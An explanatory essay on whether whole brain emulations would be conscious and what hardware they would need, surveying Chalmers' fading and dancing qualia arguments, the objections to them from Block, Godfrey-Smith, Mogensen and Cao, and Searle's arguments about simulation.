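# Whether mind uploads would have experiences, and what hardware they would need

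## What a mind upload is and what is being asked about it

A mind upload is a detailed copy of a particular brain's organisation, running on artificial hardware. The brain is usually human, and most people imagine the hardware as a digital computer, though it need not be. Nobody has uploaded a person. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the most complete models so far cover the brains of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, and even those leave out much of the biology.

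The idea goes back at least to 1929, when J. D. Bernal imagined people swapping their brain cells for synthetic ones. Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis sixty years later. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up an engineering roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists and specialists in brain scanning and computing. Researchers still call the project "whole brain emulation" and use most of the roadmap's framework.

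A simulation of a brain only has to match its outputs, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either recall the event or fail to. So a chatbot that talks like a dead relative is not an upload, even if the imitation is very good.

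### How someone would make one

Most proposed methods would destroy the original brain. A laboratory fixes the tissue chemically, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and images each slice, typically with an electron microscope. Software then produces a wiring diagram by tracing every neuron from slice to slice and marking the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A working model also requires knowing how strong each synapse is, how readily each neuron fires and which chemicals it releases. Electron microscopes reveal little of this. For instance, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, but they look like any others in the images. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want recordings of activity in the living brain, to estimate the missing values and to test the finished model.

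The computer then runs the model, calculating each part's next state from the current state of everything that acts on it. The emulated brain also needs a simulated or robotic body, since people cut off from sensation and movement develop problems with perception and thinking within days.

A scan of dead brain tissue records its structure but not the activity that was under way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the upload to lose its memories of the time just before the scan, and perhaps not much more. They point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered as themselves even though their brain activity had stopped for a while.

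The alternative to scanning and copying is gradual replacement. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a version in which a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a living brain, learns to do what that neuron does, and takes its place. The process repeats until no neurons remain, and the processing may by then have moved to an outside computer by radio. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this will come first, because the machinery would have to read a changing organ and connect itself to it at the same time. Philosophers still care about gradual replacement because a well-known argument that uploads would be conscious uses it. If both routes end with the same model on the same machine, the choice of route probably doesn't affect what the machine feels, though it may matter a great deal to someone wondering whether they would survive.

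### How much detail to copy

Any copy of a brain is made at some level of detail, or grain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. From the fourth level down, each level includes the detail in the one above it and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing, described abstractly | Anything that corresponds to a piece of brain |
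| 2. Brain regions | Regions, joined by wiring common to the species | Whatever distinguishes one person's wiring from another's |
| 3. Neuron populations | Connections, with activity averaged over time | The timing of single spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | Computation inside the branches of one neuron |
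| 5. Electrical compartments | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small segments of each neuron | Dopamine drifting from one synapse to others up to 20 micrometres away |
| 6. Small molecules | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | Changes in gene expression, which long-term learning needs |
| 7–9. Proteins | Gene expression, and the amounts, states and locations of proteins | Chance events among the few molecules in a single synapse |
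| 10. Single molecules | The position or random behaviour of each molecule | Quantum interactions |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing that anyone has identified |

A neuron-by-neuron wiring diagram, called a connectome, has no row of its own. It is raw material for the models from about level 3 downwards. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) lists important things a connectome omits: hormones, electrical connections between neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as serotonin that alter how neurons respond. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and neuromodulators act on all of them. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In people, a drug can rapidly bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore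 be in very different states of mind.

In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, participants generally expected an emulation to need a model at levels 4 to 6. Two had more hope for coarser models, and two thought an emulation might need levels 8 or 9, at least to begin with. Fiala thought nothing coarser than level 4 could capture what is specific to an individual brain, which would make level 4 the minimum for uploading a particular person. A show of hands from 2007 is weak evidence. The organisers had also kept philosophy of mind off the agenda, so the participants were estimating how much detail a model needs to work like a brain, and having experiences like a brain's might require more or less. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

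Mind uploading depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that small-scale events do not disturb large-scale ones. Computers have this property, so you can predict what a program will do from its logic without following the currents through the chips. Turbulent fluids do not. If brains lack it too, a model that leaves out the small scale will also get the large scale wrong. Even a copy that gets the large scale right is only similar to the original. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy functions slightly differently, and someone has to decide whether that difference matters.

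### Experience, substrate and two rival views

A system has **experience**, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Seth writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably does not feel like anything to be a stone. The feeling need not be an emotion; seeing a patch of grey is enough. Experience is different from intelligence, which is what a system can do. Tests of ability can measure intelligence, but no instrument measures experience.

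A **substrate** is the physical material and mechanism in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Brains and calculators can both do addition despite their different substrates, whereas digestion requires real chemistry acting on real food. Much of the argument about uploads is over whether experience is more like addition or digestion. Substrate flexibility is the intermediate claim that experience can occur in some materials other than living tissue, though not necessarily in all.

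**Computational functionalism** is the view that performing the right computations is sufficient for experience. Plain functionalism holds that experience depends on what a system does and how its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of. The computational version adds that the relevant activity is computation in Alan Turing's sense, applying finite rules to a finite set of symbols. A general-purpose computer with enough memory can carry out any such computation, so on this view an ordinary data centre could host an upload that has experiences. Seth notes that a functionalist can reject the claim about computation, because the function that matters might involve exact timing or continuous electrical fields, which a digital machine can only approximate.

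**Biological naturalism** is a family of views on which experience depends on biological properties. In Seth's version, only living systems have experiences, though perhaps not all of them do. John Searle's older version also emphasizes the particular causal powers of brain chemistry. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) divide these views by whether biology matters because of what it is made of or because of what it does. If it matters because living matter processes information in ways that chips cannot, biological naturalism and computational functionalism could both be true. They could also both be false, so an argument against one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

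### Three questions about an upload

Chalmers keeps apart three questions that popular discussion tends to run together:

- Does the upload have any experience at all?
- If so, is its experience like that of the original brain?
- Is the upload the same person as the original?

An upload could have experiences that differ from the original person's. It might see in washed-out colours, or lack bodily feeling because its makers gave it a crude body. Even if its experiences were of the same kind, it would not necessarily be the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him. Identity has its own literature, on survival and what makes a person continue over time, and is not discussed further here.

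### Two claims to examine

What remains is whether an upload would feel anything, and whether it would feel the way its original did. Two claims bear on both.

1. **The hardware claim.** An upload feels nothing unless its hardware reproduces detailed features of mammalian brains.
2. **The brain-research claim.** Only the study of human and animal brains can reveal which features matter.

The best case for the hardware claim starts from how little anyone knows about consciousness. Philosophers distinguish a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that fills it. In humans, certain roles and certain biological realisers occur together with consciousness, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the roles, the realisers or both. An upload keeps the roles, down to some level of detail,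 but discards the realisers, so the evidence from humans so far gives no guidance on whether it would be conscious. The upload's behaviour would not help, because a faithful copy of a person who talks about their feelings will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. On this view, the cautious course is to assume that the missing biology matters until someone shows otherwise.

That reasoning supports caution about leaving things out. It does not pick out mammals, and the claim is easy to confuse with two others.

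One view, held by Godfrey-Smith, is that an upload's hardware needs *some brain-like features*. Nervous systems combine signals that pass from cell to cell across synapses with slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms across many neurons, which an EEG picks up as "brain waves". He conjectures that this combination is central to experience. Flies have it, so on his view experience doesn't require a cortex. A machine with both features might have experiences without being alive, and perhaps without being made of the same materials as us, but he thinks it would need different hardware from today's computers. Neuromorphic chips, whose physical parts behave like neurons and synapses, might be a step in that direction. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible later revival, mentions that some expect an emulation to need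 neuromorphic chips.

The other is that it needs *living tissue*. Taken literally, this is stricter than Seth's position, because he allows that life need not be carbon-based. On his view, an artificial system that was alive in the relevant sense could meet the requirement, but a conventional computer could not, however exact its model of a brain.

A different claim is that an upload needs *mammalian features*. The six-layered neocortex is an obvious candidate. If experience of any kind required one, octopuses and flies would have no experiences. Good evidence that an octopus feels pain would therefore undermine the mammalian version but not the other two. Its defenders could still make the weaker claim that an upload needs mammalian detail to feel *like a mammal*, which could be true even if much simpler hardware were enough for some experience.

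The brain-research claim has a different basis. No instrument detects experience, so researchers have to start with creatures they already have reason to think are conscious. They can change one physical feature in a human, ask the person what changed, and compare the answer with what happens in other animals. They can't do anything similar with a machine whose reports are in doubt. Someone could accept all this and still reject the hardware claim if they expected the research to show that the material hardly matters.

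The weak point is the step from "necessary in brains" to "necessary". Klatzmann and Doerig use the example of adding whole numbers. People rely on biological features of the brain to add, and a neuroscientist could correctly identify those features, but calculators add without any of them.

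## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument that an upload would have experiences starts with a living person whose neurons are replaced one at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn gave an early version in 1980, in a reply to John Searle. Suppose computer chips replaced more and more of your brain cells, and each chip had the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn predicted that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" (quoted in Cao 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*).

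That leaves open what you would feel. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used the same scenario to argue that your experiences would continue too. (Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, "qualia".) He was defending a principle of organisational invariance: if a system has experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences.

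A description of a system's functional organisation lists the system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that fix each part's next state from the earlier states of all the parts and from outside inputs. It leaves out what the parts are made of. The same brain has many functional organisations, because you could describe it coarsely, as two hemispheres affecting each other, or neuron by neuron. The principle concerns a description detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects the neuron level to suffice. He grants that a perfect copy without experiences is conceivable, but claims that the actual laws of nature rule it out.

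Intuition alone had not settled whether anything organized like a brain would have experiences. Ned Block had imagined the population of China exchanging signals in the pattern of a brain's neurons. Many people find it absurd that the crowd as a whole would feel anything, but it is just as hard to see why the hundred billion neurons in a brain give rise to feeling.

### Could experience fade unnoticed?

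In the first step, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and turn its output back into signals the neighbouring cells can respond to. Once two neighbouring neurons have both been replaced, their chips can communicate digitally and the converters between them are no longer needed. If glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, matter to how the brain works, chips replace them too. By the end, biochemistry plays no essential role in the processing.

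The argument then runs as follows:

1. Chips could replace every neuron, and any other part that matters, without altering the brain's functional organisation.
2. Suppose the fully replaced brain feels nothing. Then somewhere in the series experience either stops all at once or fades out gradually.
3. It does not stop all at once, because a single tiny replacement would have to wipe out a rich field of experience.
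4. It does not fade out, because somebody in the middle of the series would then be conscious, rational and attentive, and yet wrong about almost everything they were feeling.
5. So the fully replaced brain does have experiences.

Chalmers only briefly considers the possibility that experience would vanish suddenly. He argues that any cut-off, such as half the neurons or a quarter, would be arbitrary, and that if one neuron made the difference, you could replace it a few molecules at a time and face the same problem. But small causes sometimes have abrupt effects. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience follows an equation with a tipping point, so that losing slightly too many neurons sends it to zero. He replies that they give no reason to think vividness follows such an equation,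 and that even if it did, it would fall continuously over time rather than jump.

Fading is harder to rule out. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe, halfway through the series, at a basketball game. The original person saw bright red and yellow shirts, heard a roaring crowd and had a throbbing headache. If experience fades, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But Joe works exactly as the original did, so he praises the bright shirts, complains about the noise and can still sort shades of red that all look alike to him. If what someone believes depends only on how his brain functions, Joe also believes what he says. Chalmers finds it very hard to accept that someone could reason perfectly well and be so wrong about his own experience.

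People lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but the way they function also changes, and a drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake. A few patients with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe's is not.

Searle described the middle of the series differently. As the chips go in, you realise you are going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Your beliefs would be accurate but would have no effect on what you say. Chalmers points out that nothing in your head could be the physical basis of these new beliefs, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before and the chips are doing what the lost neurons did. You could have these beliefs only if beliefs did not depend on what happens in the brain.

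### The switch between brain and duplicate

If the fading argument works, the replaced brain has experiences, but they might differ from the original brain's. Perhaps chips produce an experience of blue where neurons produced red, with every distinction between colours intact. People halfway through the series would then see intermediate colours and, unlike Joe, would be right about how vivid and varied those colours were.

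The dancing-qualia argument addresses this possibility. Suppose the series is divided into ten stages, and one end sees red while the other sees blue. The experiences at some neighbouring pair of stages must differ enough for a single person who had both to notice, because ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue. The two brains in that pair differ in only a tenth of their parts. Now suppose a chip version of that tenth is installed in the first person's head beside the natural tissue, with a switch that determines which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain. If the switch is flipped while the person is looking at an apple, the apple turns from red to blue for that person, and with repeated flips the colours dance back and forth. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person doesn't flinch or remark on anything, even when paying full attention.

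So the fading argument supports the claim that an upload would have experiences, and the dancing argument supports the further claim that they would be like the original's. The switch can also be used against the idea that the replaced brain feels nothing, since vivid experiences would then alternate with faint ones without the person noticing. In 1995 Chalmers thought this made the dancing argument more convincing, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now ranks the fading argument higher.

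Chalmers also suggests that if hardware mattered, your experiences might be changing right now without your noticing. Molecules in your brain are constantly changing while the functions stay the same, and he sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should matter if those changes don't. But a biological theorist can fairly easily reply that a neuron is still a living neuron after some of its molecules are replaced, while a chip was never alive.

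Chalmers admits that the switch leaves some gaps. It cannot rule out very slight differences, such as a marginally darker red, or differences in things the person isn't attending to. It also cannot be run directly on a duplicate much faster or slower than the brain, because the two would not work together. This matters for uploads, which might run at any speed. Chalmers suggests imagining one system slowed down or sped up to match the other, which leaves open only the odd possibility that speed alone changes what red looks like.

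The last gap in the argument is that it does not exclude a dependence of experience on the past, since flipping a switch cannot change where a person was born. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, doubts that an exact functional copy would have the same experiences, and compares it with two artworks that look identical but mean different things. Such artworks usually differ in meaning because of who made them and when. For experience to work that way, the distant past would have to affect what you feel now without leaving any trace in your present brain, and nobody has given much reason to believe this. Hauskeller himself says only that such a difference in experience is conceivable, and perhaps unlikely.

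### From gradual replacement to a scanned upload

Most people who expect uploading expect it to start with a scan, and Chalmers returned to the argument in 2010 with this in mind. If consciousness survives to the end of a gradual replacement, then any system with that organisation is conscious, however it came about. A scanned upload with the same organisation would therefore have the same kinds of experience. He adds that a simulation shares the properties of the original that depend only on organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer, though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. If experience also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of a brain has it.

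If the upload is accurate, the only objection to making it from a scan instead of by gradual replacement is the one about history. Accuracy is a bigger problem. In gradual replacement, the engineers can check each device against the living neuron before it takes over. After a scan, the people building the model have to estimate whatever the images of dead tissue don't show, and the argument applies to their upload only to the extent that their estimates are right.

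Running an upload in a data centre may also change the hardware, from one chip per neuron in the head to far fewer processors that take turns calculating what all the neurons would do. Chalmers addresses this with further steps in which tiny people replace the neurons, each following the rules of one cell. The workers then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every part's state, until only one worker is left. Any experiences would belong to the system of records, and the worker would just keep it going. But as Chalmers says himself, this holds only if the records preserve the original causal organisation. People dispute whether software on an ordinary computer meets that condition, and replacing neurons with individual chips does not settle the question.

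### Would the person know?

Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, it would change as the chips went in, whatever the person did or said. Someone who calls that absurd because the person wouldn't notice assumes that experience and noticing go together in any material, which Block disputes.

Seth takes up the objection and adds that your experience can change without your noticing. To notice a change, you have to compare what you are experiencing with what you remember, and the comparison can fail. He cites work by the psychologists Simons and Levin on change blindness, in which people miss surprisingly large changes to a scene. This evidence is stronger against the dancing qualia argument than against the fading qualia argument. The person with the switch only has to miss a change, whereas Joe misdescribes what he is experiencing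 at that moment, which involves no comparison with memory. Even against the dancing qualia argument, the evidence is limited, because people tend to miss changes when something interrupts their view or draws their attention away, and Chalmers' subject is staring at the apple.

Block replies more directly that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are completely misfiring, which on any natural reading is a malfunction. Chalmers denies that Joe is malfunctioning, because Joe functions exactly as the original did. Mogensen agrees with Block that this begs the question, because it defines a malfunction by functional organisation alone. Mogensen still thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

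Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it is not absurd to think introspection would miss a real difference in experience after a switch if the signals it relies on, which travel from the back of the brain to the front, stayed exactly the same.

It is also unclear whether Joe's reports about his experiences can be trusted. Anyone who doubts that the fully replaced brain feels anything already thinks it would report experiences it doesn't have, and Joe's reports come from the same functional organisation. Chalmers treats Joe differently because Joe is conscious and rational, and such people are generally right about their experiences. But all the evidence for that generalisation comes from people with ordinary brains, not from people who have had half their neurons replaced.

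The charge of begging the question would be decisive if Chalmers had offered a proof. He says he hasn't. On his account an opponent can accept that Joe is massively mistaken, but has to pay a price in plausibility. Block's objection lowers the price, especially for someone who already had reasons to think the material matters. It does not supply those reasons. Chalmers predicts that doubts will evaporate once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but since the friends would behave the same either way, their behaviour would be weak evidence. (Whether any experiment could detect a silent loss of experience is a further problem.)

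Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading. He compares the series to a bronze statue whose owners replace it bit by bit with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it definitely hasn't become a bronze statue of somebody else. Suppose, similarly, that an experience is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. There is then no fact about whether Joe is having the original vivid experience, but he is definitely not having a different one, such as a faint pink experience. So nobody in the series is both clearly conscious and badly wrong about what they feel.

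This reply needs two controversial assumptions. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers find unintelligible, although it is hard to see how consciousness could have evolved gradually without them. The other is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because the whole is. Without holism, the surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, and Joe would hear clearly and have no visual experience, yet sincerely believe that he could see. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily reject this reply for assuming it. One of the main reasons for rejecting holism is the theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, but that theory also weakens the fading argument, because it makes it easier to believe in experiences that people cannot report.

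### No exact duplicates

Everyone discussed so far grants that the chips do exactly what the neurons did. Godfrey-Smith rejects the idea of a perfect functional duplicate because, at a fine enough level of detail, two physically different parts never do quite the same thing. He considers this objection more basic than Block's.

A replacement chip might fire one millisecond later than the original neuron. It would still do the same thing as the neuron on a description that covers only which signals lead to which, but not on one that includes timing. Timing matters in brains partly because many processes run in parallel and some of them have to coincide. Godfrey-Smith discusses rhythms of 20 to 30 cycles a second in connection with attention in flies. At that rate, one cycle lasts between 33 and 50 milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond shifts a signal by roughly 2 to 3 per cent of a cycle.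 If the signal passes through ten such chips in a row, it arrives 20 to 30 per cent of a cycle late.

An engineer could build faster chips, but a smaller discrepancy would then appear somewhere else, such as a few ions more or less. Godfrey-Smith considers it an ill-posed question how close the timing must be for a "perfect" duplicate. Behaviour would differ slightly too, since the person might lift an arm a millimetre higher than before. Joe would then feel different and function slightly differently, which isn't paradoxical in the way that feeling less while functioning identically is meant to be. His experience could change a little at first and a lot by the end.

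The objection succeeds against the argument as Chalmers states it, but less clearly against a looser version. A Joe whose neurons run a few milliseconds late will still call the shirts bright red and complain about the noise. If he is seeing a dull pink, he is wrong about nearly everything he is feeling, and a small difference in timing doesn't make his mistake much easier to believe. A critic of the looser version has to say that experience depends on fine details that hardly affect what people report. That may be true, but then introspection is unreliable in the way Block suggests.

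When Godfrey-Smith presented the objection at a talk, Chalmers replied with an argument from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. Brains are noisy, in that random events inside a neuron make the result of an operation vary within some range. A chip that stays within that range does as well as the neuron reliably does, because the neuron could have produced the same output with slightly different noise. A close approximation is therefore as good as an exact copy for duplicating someone's cognitive capacities.

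Godfrey-Smith answers that this considers only one operation at a time. Neurons change as a result of their own activity and do not respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. A small deviation changes how the cell responds later, and the effects compound. He also counts the noise itself as another functional difference, because living systems produce it and computers mostly don't.

Whether accumulated errors matter depends on what kind they are. Your own brain would have drifted onto a different path if last week's noise had been different, and nobody thinks this threatens your experiences. If a chip's errors are random, stay within the neuron's normal range and feed into the same rules for learning, the replaced brain will also drift, but along a path the original could have taken. Chalmers' reply covers those errors, but not the errors of a chip that is always a millisecond late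 or learns by slightly different rules. Such errors all push the brain in the same direction and could eventually put it on a path the original would never have taken. The reply therefore sets a standard for engineers, and whether they could meet it depends on how much goes on in a neuron.

### Nitric oxide and protective spikes

Cao argues that the complexity of neurons counts against multiple realisability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in systems with very different physical makeup. Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he pointed out that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry, although they are unlikely to share a kind of brain state. Cao thinks the idea was a bet on how brains would turn out to work, and that forty years of neuroscience have made it less likely to be right. The standard examples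 of multiple realisability involve parts that each have one distinct job. In brains, however, evolution has tangled information processing together with metabolism. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also serves as a signal between them.

Her best-known example is nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes and so can affect cells that have no synapse with its source. Seth repeats the example and says that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide at an infeasible number of locations.

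That is a serious problem for a chip inside a living brain, which would need physical sensors all over the surface of the cell it replaced and would also have to release the gas. For an upload, the computer only has to track the simulated gas's concentration at each location, which researchers already do on a small scale. *Production and diffusion model of Nitric Oxide for bioinspired spiking neural networks* (2023) describes a simulation of the input layer of the cerebellum. A single active source affected only its own synapse, but when several sources close together were active at once, the nitric oxide also reached inactive synapses nearby. Doing the same for a whole brain might take a great deal of computation, but more powerful computers would make it easier.

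Seth's other example comes from *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* (Chintaluri and Vogels, 2023). Neurons often fire without any input, and Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that they do so to use up energy. A neuron keeps its mitochondria, which produce its ATP, ready for sudden demand. When demand is low, production stalls and electrons leak out, forming reactive oxygen species that are toxic in high doses. Firing a spike uses up ATP, which restarts production and keeps the toxins down. The same spike also sends a signal to other neurons, so the cell's signalling and its self-protection would be one process.

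That some spikes do this is a hypothesis supported by computer models and indirect evidence, though Seth describes the work as showing it. Low energy use raises levels of these toxins in other kinds of cell, but Chintaluri and Vogels say that nobody has observed this in neurons. One test they propose is to silence Purkinje cells, which normally fire on their own, and see whether toxins build up and more of the cells die.

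Even if the hypothesis is right, it is a poor argument that silicon cannot replace neurons, because Chintaluri and Vogels simulated the effect. They built a network of 10,000 model neurons and gave each one a variable that tracked its energy use, along with a current that depended on that variable. When they cut off outside input, the network fell silent. The current then set off a few spikes, which spread until the whole network was active again. An extra variable was enough to reproduce the effect on firing, even though the model neurons had no mitochondria and needed no protection. The simulation does lack the protection itself, so if experience depends on cells keeping themselves alive, a chip with exactly the right firing pattern would still be missing something. But that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

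Both examples therefore show difficulty, not impossibility. Cao's better argument for impossibility is about the computing that molecular detail would require. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing, and simulating a whole brain in that much detail might need more time and space than any physically possible machine would have. This argument depends on whether a copy needs that much detail. Most participants in the Oxford workshop guessed that an emulation could work at a level much coarser than single proteins. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, but she doubts that the whole collection of processes that make up ordinary mental life could be reproduced.

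Existing hardware is far from good enough to test this. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* describes silicon chips that recreate the ion channels of rat neurons from the hippocampus and from circuits that control breathing. These chips copy a cell's electrical behaviour, which is only part of what Cao says a replacement would have to copy.

### What the argument establishes

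If all the premises hold, experience depends only on functional organisation, and the hardware claim is false as stated. Mammalian biochemistry would matter only for what it contributes to that organisation, though that could still be a lot. If nitric oxide changes how a brain works, an upload has to include its effects, and the argument doesn't support a simpler model that leaves them out.

The principle also covers only systems that share a brain's organisation, and Mogensen notes that it could be true even if only neurons and glia can have that organisation. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. Chalmers could be right about it, then, even if it applied to no silicon upload. Seth therefore sees little value in imagining duplicates that the laws of nature may forbid. But the constraints are looser for uploads than for implanted chips, since an upload doesn't have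 to fit inside a skull or keep pace with living tissue. A close functional copy in a data centre could be possible even if nobody could ever replace a living brain neuron by neuron.

For copies that close, the argument depends mostly on the premise that a conscious, rational person cannot be badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Block and Schwitzgebel challenge this premise directly. Godfrey-Smith's objection leads back to it once the replacements need only have nearly the same function as the original neurons, because his critics can then ask why such a small difference should cause a large loss of experience that the person doesn't report. Mogensen accepts the premise and avoids the conclusion, but only by relying on holism. The premise is plausible for people with ordinary brains, and it gives us a reason to expect that a faithful upload would have experiences. But the argument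 depends on applying it to a brain that is half silicon, where it is much less certain.

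## Whether software has the causal structure of the brain it simulates

An upload in a data centre represents neurons as numbers in memory, which shared processors update, so each neuron doesn't have its own chip. Someone who accepts the replacement argument for chips in the head can therefore still ask whether the computer has the brain's organisation or only describes it. This is the difference between realising a process (making it actually occur) and simulating it (computing a description of it).

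### Searle's water pipes

In his best-known paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he could answer written questions so well that people outside would take him for a Chinese speaker, but he wouldn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. The paper is mainly about understanding language, but Searle and many others later applied its argument to experience.

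Searle considered the reply that a program could simulate a native Chinese speaker's brain, firing by firing, instead of following rules about Chinese conversation. Such a program would be very like an upload. Searle answered by imagining a man who opens and closes valves on a vast set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and a program tells the man which valves to turn. After he turns the right ones, an answer in Chinese comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but lack the power of real firings to cause mental states. He made the same point by noting that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get them wet.

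The pipe example is weak evidence because it relies on the same sort of intuition as Block's nation of people exchanging signals. Nobody can picture plumbing with as many junctions as a brain has synapses, so people's sense that such plumbing couldn't possibly understand Chinese isn't very informative.

Searle argued that running a program is never sufficient for having a mind, whatever the program is. A program is a set of formal rules, which pipes, silicon or a clerk could carry out. He thought that brains are machines and that they think, although he is often remembered as claiming that machines can't. He also thought that an artificial machine with the brain's causal powers would have a mind, and that it was an empirical question whether very different materials could have those powers. If silicon turned out to have them, an upload running on it would have a mind because of what the silicon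 does physically, not merely because it runs the right program.

Searle therefore does not support the claim that an upload's hardware must reproduce mammalian detail. He also gives little help in working out what it must reproduce, because he never said which causal powers he meant.

### Storms and calculators

A simulation of something is sometimes a real instance of it. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, but software that simulates a calculator's logic gates really does add 2 and 2 to get 4. *From cacophony to hierarchy* contrasts a simulated tikka masala, which isn't a tikka masala, with digital currency, which is real currency. People who expect uploads to have experiences think that minds are more like addition and currency, so a simulated mind would be a real one.

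Some of them also reply that a simulated storm does make the simulated people in it wet. Seth answers that this assumes what is in question. The simulation contains numbers that represent water on skin, but whether anyone in it *feels* wet depends on whether simulated people have experiences. Someone who doubts that uploads have experiences will doubt that these people do too.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* analyses the disagreement using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A simulation keeps the algorithm but not the original implementation. It therefore keeps any property that depends only on the algorithm, such as the ability to add, and loses any property that depends on the implementation, such as wetness. We can't draw conclusions about uploads from the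 storm analogy without knowing which level experience depends on. Searle assumes an answer to that question, and the calculator analogy also relies on an assumed answer.

Marr's levels are also too coarse here, because "implementation" covers both the chemistry of a cell and how a machine's parts are connected. *From cacophony to hierarchy* therefore divides implementation into further levels. One is a system's intrinsic causal structure, meaning which physical parts affect which others, whatever they are made of. If experience depends on that level, software on an ordinary computer might lack experience for reasons unrelated to biology, and a different kind of silicon machine might have it.

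### Labels and mechanisms

Searle later made the more radical objection that nothing in the physics of a chip makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0, because people assign those labels. If he is right, observers partly determine whether a machine is running a brain emulation, but they can't determine whether somebody is in pain. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a recent version of this objection by Lerchner. The same fluctuating voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, an inverted and reversed version of it, or a series of stock prices, depending on how someone reads it.

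Ma and Kanai accept this point about labels but deny that it extends to mechanisms. Calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, but the voltage opens the next gate whatever anyone calls it. Many interpretations fit a single recorded sequence of voltages, but most of them don't fit how the working circuit would have responded to changes that never happened.

At one level, a brain emulation has some of the brain's causal organisation. If an engineer alters the stored value for one simulated neuron, the values for the neurons it connects to will change much as those neurons' activity would in the brain. A film of brain activity lacks this organisation, because altering one frame has no effect on the next.

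Software that simulates a brain might still lack the part of the brain's causal structure that matters for experience. Ma and Kanai point out that a system can simulate a causal process at one level without having the relevant organisation at another. In an ordinary computer, the stored values for two neurons affect each other only through processors, memory and a clock. Whether this is the same causal organisation as two cells joined by a synapse depends on which parts and effects count. Integrated information theory has precise rules for deciding this.

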